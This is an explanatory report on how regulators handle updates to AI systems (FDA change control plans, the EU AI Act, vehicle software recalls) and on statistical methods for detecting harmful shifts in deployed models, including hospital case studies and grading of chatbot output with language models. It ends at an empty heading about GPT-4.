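The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a text from December 2024. It isn't binding, but it tells manufacturers what reviewers expect. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It also states whether software or staff will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
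- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The manufacturer should keep its test data separate from its training data and compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It may test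 again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

A manufacturer can't use a plan to change what a device is for. One of FDA's examples is a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it under an authorised plan and finds that it can now predict instability. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Changes too minor to need an application don't need a plan either, but the manufacturer must record them in its files.

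If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seize it or go to court. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, says plans may cover automatic updates and versions adapted to one site or patient. FDA treats automatic updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the guidance does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for a manufacturer to replace the model freely.

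FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. FDA raises other points only as questions for the manufacturer to consider, such as whether users can refuse an update, whether they will see the version number beside each result, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data and report any changed results.

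### A plan for an imaging tool

One of FDA's examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. FDA gives no figures for this example, so the figures below are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model once a year to catch more misplaced tubes. Accept images from other X-ray machines that meet a stated minimum resolution. Staff release each version, and every hospital gets the same one. |
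| Data | New X-rays from at least five hospitals. Two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements. Images from two of the hospitals serve only for testing. |
| Retraining | The model's weights may change. Its structure and the kind of input it takes may not. |
| Required results | The new version catches significantly more misplaced tubes than the original. The evidence rules out a fall in specificity of more than 2 percentage points from the original or the latest version. Sensitivity on each type of machine is no more than 5 points lower. |
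| Release | Hospitals receive the new performance figures 30 days ahead. The version number appears beside every flag, and the manufacturer can restore the previous version. |
| Impact assessment | Extra false alarms could delay other urgent X-rays, and training on new machines could make results worse on old ones. The limits on specificity and on each machine's results address these risks. |

After a year, the manufacturer tests a retrained version on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones. The original catches 440 of the 500 misplaced tubes and the new version catches 460, a statistically significant improvement. It fixes 35 of the original's misses but adds 15 new ones. On the 2,000 X-rays with correctly placed tubes, it fixes 60 false alarms and adds 70, so specificity falls from 90% to 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −1.6 to +0.6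 points. If the results for each machine are also good enough, the manufacturer can release this version without asking FDA.

If the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to spot collapsed lungs just as accurately, it still has to apply again, because the plan covers only feeding tubes. It would probably also have to apply again if it could find only one radiologist to label the new images, even if the retrained model met every target. FDA reaches that conclusion in a similar example, where the maker of a ventilator program can't use the reference standard it had promised.

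### Plans in use

One real case is Fibresolve, a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, in chest CT scans. Its first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when the lung measurement is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

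The second version correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and 191 of the 217 without it, up from 188. Sensitivity therefore rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, so the update must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. By McNemar's test, these disagreements are too few to show that the new version is better.

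The update still met the plan's requirements, which allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse. That margin is wide for a program that catches 41% of cases, since a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now catches. The comparison also used patients from registries and trials that ran from 2005 to 2018, so it is weak evidence about patients in 2026.

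Few manufacturers use such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch's report *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The share may rise, because FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. The researchers found no clear explanation for the low numbers, since both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers had obtained plans.

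The public information about these plans is often incomplete. For about a quarter of the plans, it mentioned no arrangement for notifying users. Of the rest, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on notices in the device's interface, 30% on direct messages and 18% on release notes, and many used more than one. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update.

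There seems to be no public count of devices that learn continuously. FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising them after release, describes marketed devices as generally locked. Even a change within an authorised plan goes through controlled validation first, so in practice these plans have mostly allowed occasional new versions of a locked model.

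Regulators are still extending the approach. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance on change control plans for all medical software. This guidance also assumes that the intended use stays the same. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on these devices by autumn 2027. The manufacturer of a device built on a hosted language model can't promise to test every change if the device calls an alias that the provider may point at a new model.

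### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and programs that score credit or select job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Some systems must be assessed by an outside body, while providers can assess others themselves.

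Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. This is similar in effect to an FDA plan but applies well beyond medicine.

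Both parts of the definition are open to interpretation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about its planned changes. The provider of a credit-scoring model might only need to say that it will retrain the model every month on recent applications, or it might also have to state limits on how far the scores can move. It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a figure, so a lender whose model's accuracy falls from 85% to 83% after retraining can't tell from the text whether it needs a new assessment. If a hospital or bank makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the provider's duties.

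Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. The sepsis model described earlier had such a loop, but its hospital retrained it in separate steps. The Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so a developer could argue that this part of Article 15 doesn't apply to scheduled retraining, even though the same loop can arise.

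Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies. As written, this covers slow decline as well as sudden failure. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture slow decline because gradual deterioration is not a reportable event.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Freyer and colleagues confirm that medical devices fall under the later date. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for medical devices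 where device law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to decide how.

A system already on the market when the requirements take effect will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when retraining would make it more accurate.

European device law and the AI Act have different tests for significant changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to device law, and by late August 2026 legislators had not finished negotiating. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but note that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. It is of little use for a diagnostic model that learns from every new case, or for an agent that consults a database others keep updating.

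### When a general-purpose model changes

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers don't need a conformity assessment before releasing or updating a model, but they must keep its technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

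The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. They suggest that another company becomes the provider of a new model if its modifications take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴, which is a thousand times what a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ calculations would use.

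Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Even a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals, and rewriting a system prompt can change behaviour without any training. A voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models addresses changes in risk more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when a change materially undermines their earlier reasons for considering the model acceptably safe. The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the provider is the first to judge whether its own update qualifies.

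### Software updates as car recalls

American car makers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval for each software update. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, usually acts after a problem appears. If a fault poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must announce a recall, even if it can fix every car over the internet.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars because its Autosteer feature might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 the US auto safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, after cars that had received it crashed. The regulator also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

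The driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars in February 2024, after two of them had hit the same towed pickup truck. Waymo had finished updating the cars the month before, so the recall didn't delay the repair, but it put the fault, the number of cars and the remedy on the public record.

Countries that apply United Nations Regulation 156, including those in the EU, check some vehicle software updates before release. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing software and must work out whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. It must also tell the vehicle's user what the update is for and which functions it changes.

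### The case for and against approving a procedure

The main argument for advance plans is that patients get improvements sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without them repeated applications could hold up useful updates. Waiting can make a system less accurate, as at the Perth children's hospital, where bed forecasts were worse with yearly retraining than with monthly. A plan also makes the manufacturer choose its test and required results before it sees how the new version performs, so it can't later pick whichever measure looks best.

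The main objection is that the regulator approves a procedure without seeing what it will produce. FDA asks for a summary of past changes when the manufacturer next applies, but doesn't intend to re-review whether changes made under the plan were adequate. A mistake in the plan, such as test requirements that are too lenient, can therefore affect every later update. A manufacturer that too readily blames a failed test on something outside the plan also gets a second chance. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing a test, a second attempt raises its chance to almost 10%.

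FDA limits how far an unreviewed version can influence later products. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the new device's maker must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, unless FDA has since cleared the updated version in another application.

The Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, objects to FDA's guidance from the opposite side. It called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans, according to BioWorld's *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*. Freyer and colleagues say manufacturers' experience in the US shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

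Manufacturers must plan changes in advance, but they can plan a remedy without predicting what will cause the problem. A plan written in 2018 would not have mentioned COVID-19, but it could have allowed retraining whenever incoming data drifted past a set limit, a trigger that FDA's guidance accepts. The plan could not have added a new use, such as diagnosing COVID-19.

Nobody appears to have compared patients' results under advance plans with those under separate approvals, so the case for plans rests mostly on reasoning. The case is strongest for narrow changes like the one to the feeding-tube program, where radiologists can establish the right answer for every test image. It is weaker where outcomes take months to arrive or the test cases are old. Fibresolve's second version passed its tests on data from patients from 2018 and earlier, and only results from current patients can show whether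 it still performs as well.

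## Monitoring a live system for harmful shifts

An operator can monitor a live system's inputs, outputs and accuracy. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but they don't directly show whether the outputs are correct. To measure accuracy, the operator needs the correct answers, called labels, but these can take weeks to arrive, and some never do.

| What the operator watches | Available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
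|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Immediately | A new scanner, older patients, a broken data feed | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Outputs | Immediately | A rise or fall in the number of alerts | New errors that leave the mix of outputs the same |
| Correctness | When labels arrive | A rise in the error rate | Harm to a small group, if the operator tracks only the average |

A system's outputs can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of a medical test, a larger share of positive results were wrong once the illness became less common, though accuracy stayed at 90%. The share of patients who tested positive also fell, from 18% to 11.6%. A clinic that counted positive results would notice a drop of that size within about 1,000 patients, even without knowing which of them were ill.

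### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The operator compares recent data with a reference set from a period when the system worked well. Standard tests work well for a single number such as age, but an X-ray has thousands of pixels, so the operator needs a statistic that compares many measurements at once.

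One common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used the kernel

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between cases a and b, and σ is the median distance between cases in the two sets combined. Identical cases score 1, and the score approaches 0 as the distance grows. The statistic is then

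MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The averages leave out each case's similarity to itself. If both sets come from the same distribution, cases are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose a blood marker read 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four patients last year, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in four patients this week. The median distance between readings is 3, so readings one unit apart have a similarity of exp(−1/3), or 0.72, and readings three units apart have a similarity of 0.05. The average similarity is 0.454 within each set and 0.088 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.454 + 0.454 − 2 × 0.088, or 0.73.

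A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 0.73 is surprisingly high. The operator pools the eight readings, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates MMD² each time. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.73. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a high value would be 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Larger sets have too many possible divisions to try, so operators use a random selection of perhaps 1,000.

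Another approach is to train a second model to distinguish reference cases from recent ones. If it does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ. The operator can then look at the cases it most confidently labels as recent, which often show what has changed.

### What experiments on shift detection found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many such tests on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. They altered the images with noise, rotation and other distortions, or removed some images of one class, and then gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images from the changed collection.

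The best method compared the probabilities that the original model assigned to each class, rather than the images themselves, with a separate test for each class and a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. With 200 images, it detected 83% of large shifts but only 18% of small ones. Training a second model to tell old images from new worked poorly with 100 images or fewer but improved with larger samples.

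Later studies tried similar methods on hospital data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay. The model's average AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would have missed a major change in its patients.

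The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially, using sets of 4,000 X-rays. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. With sets of only 500 X-rays, the test did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so a warning could come too late.

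*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. It did detect a shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An operator guessing which change would matter might well have picked the new heart test.

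The researchers detected no shift from COVID-19 when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but they did detect one in April 2020 when they compared 14 days at a time. A short window can catch a brief change that a long one averages away, but it contains fewer cases, so small shifts are harder to detect.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A shift in the inputs doesn't always make a model less accurate. In *Failing Loudly*, the tests detected a clear difference between photographs of objects taken from different angles, but the model classified both sets equally well. The tests even found a shift, also harmless, between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

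Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than raising an alarm over a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the model has seen many such patients and their risk is easy to predict. If a new strain of microbe is especially severe in children, the patients' ages may stay the same while the model badly underestimates the children's risk. This second case is a concept shift, and testing the inputs or outputs can't detect it, because the inputs haven't changed and the model gives them the same scores as before.

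In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a monitor can raise an alarm about a change that does no harm. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates its answer from that list. The researchers altered the representations of chest X-rays in two models in directions that could not affect the answers. Monitoring the representations triggered an alarm in all six experiments, while monitoring the outputs triggered none.

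They also distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the model's average predicted probabilities, a simpler measure than either, best predicted harm as measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes). When they instead measured harm by how well the model ranked patients, an MMD-type measure of the representations predicted it best. Neither model had reached the minimum accuracy the researchers had set for these X-rays, so the study is better evidence about what monitors respond to than about how well they would protect patients.

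To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggest labelling the few recent cases that look most unlike the old data. If the model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than measuring accuracy on all recent cases, but it can't find a concept shift among cases that look ordinary. An operator therefore also needs labels for a random sample of cases, even when no alarm has gone off.

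### Tracking errors with a CUSUM chart

When labels arrive regularly, the operator can track errors with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of cases wrong, and the operator wants to know quickly if this rises to 20%. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each error adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693, to a running sum. A correct answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118. The sum after case t is

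Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

where wₜ is 0.693 for an error and −0.118 for a correct answer. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

Each error adds 0.693 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.118, so about six correct answers cancel one error. While the error rate is 10%, the average change per case is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At an error rate of 20%, the average change is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = +0.044, so the sum climbs. The sum can't fall below zero because a long run of good results would otherwise build up a large negative total that new errors would have to cancel before the operator noticed anything.

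The threshold sets the balance between detection delay, which is how long a real change goes unflagged, and false alarms. These are approximate averages for this chart:

| Threshold | Detection delay after errors double | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 cases | 600 cases |
| 5 | 100 cases | 5,000 cases |
| 7 | 140 cases | 40,000 cases |

A hospital that gets 100 labels a week would have a false alarm about every six weeks with a threshold of 3, but only about every eight years with a threshold of 7. The higher threshold delays detection by about six days, so it is usually the better choice. Waiting for labels adds to the delay. If the hospital learns outcomes after a month, it will detect a change at least a month late whatever threshold it chooses.

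The chart works best for the change it was designed to find. If the error rate rises to 30%, the sum climbs almost three times as fast as it does for that change. If it rises only to 14%, the sum still drifts downwards on average, and the chart may take a very long time to raise an alarm. To detect smaller increases, an operator has to set different weights and accept a longer delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method whose expected delay is also shorter when the shift increases the model's errors more.

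### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

An operator who runs an ordinary significance test every week will probably get a false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so over 52 weeks, with new data each week, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Adding each week's data to the old data and testing the total doesn't solve the problem. The risk grows more slowly because successive tests share data, but a chance fluctuation still has to cross the test's threshold only once to cause a false alarm.

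The operator could lower the threshold for each of the 52 tests to about 0.1%, which would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But stricter tests need much more data to detect a real change. The operator would also have to fix the number of tests in advance, and nobody knows how long a system will stay in use.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the operator checks them. The operator calculates an upper bound on the model's original error rate from a labelled test set and chooses how large an increase to tolerate. After release, the operator updates a lower bound on the live error rate as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when this lower bound exceeds the original upper bound plus the tolerance. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the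 chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a level the operator chooses, such as 5%.

Suppose a model got 10% of its test cases wrong, the upper bound is 12.5%, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm goes off only when the operator can be confident that the live error rate is above 17.5%. This method ignores harmless shifts because it tracks only errors. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, a network that read handwritten digits handled several visible distortions but did much worse when the digits were moved within the image, which was arguably the distortion that looked least harmful to people.

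A late change can be hard to detect if the bound covers the average error rate since release. In the same example, suppose the model makes 10% errors on its first 10,000 cases and 20% on every case after that. The average passes 17.5% only after another 30,000 cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then sets a minimum for the average time between false alarms but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. CUSUM is similar because its sum restarts whenever it reaches zero.

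### Betting against the status quo

Conformal test martingales are methods that express evidence of a shift as winnings from a bet. For each new case, the operator calculates how unusual it is, for example from how far the model's prediction was from the true value. The operator then finds p, the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

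An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that new cases will be unusual. In one simple bet, each case multiplies her money by 1.5 − p, so a case with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a case with p = 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so she can't expect to make money. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check her money after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Nine cases in a row with p = 0.1 would be enough to trigger the alarm (1.4⁹ ≈ 20.7).

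A standard martingale of this kind raises an alarm about any detectable shift, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues reweight the old cases so that the method can adjust to a mild change in the inputs. They also run a second bet on the inputs alone to help find the cause. If the main bet raises an alarm and the bet on the inputs doesn't, the likely cause is a concept shift, such as the new microbe that affects children. The main bet needs labels, so it can't detect such a shift before outcomes arrive.

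Many of these methods add each new case to their comparison set, so cases from after a shift gradually make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) prevents this by keeping the comparison set fixed. Successive p-values then depend on one another, which breaks the usual guarantee. The paper restores the guarantee by deriving and using the exact probabilities of each new rank given the earlier ones.

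The way a method chooses its bets can also make it slow to detect a late shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) examines a betting strategy designed to roughly match the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. That is a poor target when the shift comes late, because the same bet has to suit both the long ordinary period and the cases after the shift. In the paper's experiments, one method's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary cases.

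### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels are slow or expensive to get, an operator can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident about 60 patients and 70% confident about another 40. If these figures are well calibrated, it should get 57 + 28 = 85 of the 100 right. If next month only 30 of 100 patients are in the 95% group and 70 are in the 70% group, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 77.5%.

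A second method, importance weighting, gives old labelled cases more weight if they resemble the current ones. Suppose 80% of the labelled patients were under 65, and the model was right for 95% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones, giving an overall accuracy of 92%. If half of the current patients are older, each older patient in the labelled set gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each younger one gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The estimated accuracy falls to 87.5%.

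Both calculations assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this a common assumption of such methods. If, after a concept shift, the model is right for only half of the patients about whom it is 70% confident, its true accuracy next month is 63.5%, but the estimate is still 77.5%. Importance weighting also needs old cases that resemble the new ones. If the labelled set contains no patients over 90, weighting cannot show how the model performs on them.

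The best method is also hard to choose in advance. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) compared several methods under covariate shift and label shift. The researchers expected one method to improve under covariate shift when they gave it a component suited to that shift, but it did not. These estimates can help teams decide when to pay for labels, but they can't replace the labels.

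A human decision can sometimes stand in for a label. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing a model's output with the radiologist's final report. But radiologists who see the output may come to rely on it, and if they accept the model's mistakes, agreement stays high while accuracy falls.

### What monitoring catches in hospitals

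*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is one of the few operators to have described its experience in detail. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 programs that the clinic developed for its own radiologists, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Systematic monitoring began in spring 2024. Staff get automatic alerts about technical failures every day, check usage and changes in the data every week, and review each program every year.

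Two programs stopped running, and staff noticed when the weekly counts fell to zero. One maps nerve pathways in brain scans. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer sent them to that program. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, stopped after a change in the clinic's computer systems. These programs normally ran about 29 and 32 times a week, while one busy program accounted for some 8,000 runs, so a chart of total runs would have shown almost no change.

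A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail on images from a new type of CT scanner. Without it, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19. The failures they reported each looked different, and only the annual review revealed that the program could not handle the new scanners' large images and thin slices. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, so averaging over a long period had again hidden a recent change. The clinic stopped sending such images to the program and began developing a new model.

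All of these problems were breakdowns in data flow or software, which simple counts can detect. Cook and colleagues do not report how often each program's answers were wrong or how that changed over time. Their account is therefore good evidence that counting runs and failures is useful, but it provides little evidence of how well a hospital can detect a gradual loss of accuracy.

Nurses and doctors may also find a gradual loss of accuracy hard to notice. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER, a hospital model that gives no score when a patient's data are too unfamiliar. Earlier work had found that only 20.1% of its positive predictions were correct at the setting the hospital chose, so a few more false alerts won't stand out.

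Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used CUSUM charts on stored X-rays from two British hospital groups. They checked whether two commercial programs had become more or less likely to report each abnormality, after allowing for patients' age and sex. For each abnormality, they ran 5,000 simulations to find a threshold with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

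The charts flagged four changes at the first site, including one program reporting more masses in the centre of the chest. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran, so some of these alarms may be false. They could not repeat the analysis at the second site because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days. To investigate an alarm, an operator has to keep the data for longer than it takes to notice a problem.

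Luis and colleagues also measured how often four readers at each site accepted the programs' findings over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session, according to their statistical model. Without labels, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good program or had stopped checking it carefully. This is a serious problem for any monitor that treats the doctor's decision as the correct answer.

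### Monitoring language models

A chatbot's inputs and outputs are text, and most requests have no single correct answer. Operators can still track refusals, formatting errors, failed tool calls, the length of answers and how often users repeat a request. They can also convert text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning, then use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to test whether those numbers have shifted. But people ask about new subjects every day, so a test of the inputs will often find harmless shifts.

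Running a fixed set of questions at regular intervals helps separate changes in the system from changes in its users. If the answers get worse, new user behaviour can't be the cause. Customers without access to the model itself can do this too. The fixed set won't show how the system handles kinds of request that have become common since the operator wrote the questions, so the operator also needs to check samples of real conversations.

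People can check only a small share of those conversations, so operators often have another language model grade them. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader flags 80% of bad answers but also 10% of good ones. It flags 4% + 9.5% = 13.5% of all answers. If the share of bad answers doubles to 10%, the grader flags 8% + 9% = 17%, an increase of only about a quarter.

If people have measured the grader's own error rates, the operator can work backwards from the flags:

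share of bad answers = (share flagged − false-flag rate)/(detection rate − false-flag rate)

For the first case, this gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The operator can also run a CUSUM chart on the flags. With this grader, the sum would climb about a quarter as fast per answer as with perfect labels, so detection would take about four times as many answers. The automatic grader may still be worthwhile, because with a threshold of 7, the chart would reveal the doubling in about a day and a half using 1,000 automatic grades a day, compared with about a week using 50 perfect human grades a day.

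The grader can change as well. Suppose its provider updates it, and it now flags 14% of good answers instead of 10%. The chatbot hasn't changed, but the overall flag rate rises from 13.5% to 17.3%, as it would if bad answers had roughly doubled. An update that made the grader more lenient could hide a real decline. Such changes can be large, as Yu and colleagues found when they replaced one grader with a newer model.

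Operators can guard against changes in the grader by using a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, and by regularly running the grader on a stored set of answers that people have already graded. The stored answers never change, so if the share it flags moves by more than the normal variation between runs, the grader has changed. When a provider plans to withdraw the old snapshot, the operator should run the old and new graders on the same answers for a while before switching.

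Even if the grader stays the same, it can become less reliable when the chatbot changes. An updated chatbot may make mistakes that are better written and harder to spot, so the grader might catch 50% of bad answers instead of 80%. If bad answers also rose from 5% to 8% of the total, the grader would flag 13.2% of all answers (4% correctly and 9.2% wrongly), slightly less than before. Testing the grader on the stored set would not reveal the problem, because those answers came from the old chatbot. The operator can discover it only by having people grade a random sample of new answers, including ones the grader has passed.

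## Checking from outside whether a hosted model has changed

A company that rents a language model through an API can't inspect the weights, the system prompt or the servers. If its results get worse, it must judge from the answers alone whether the model has changed. Researchers have developed several tests for such customers, most of them since 2024. A much-publicised 2023 study shows that these tests can easily mislead.

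### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

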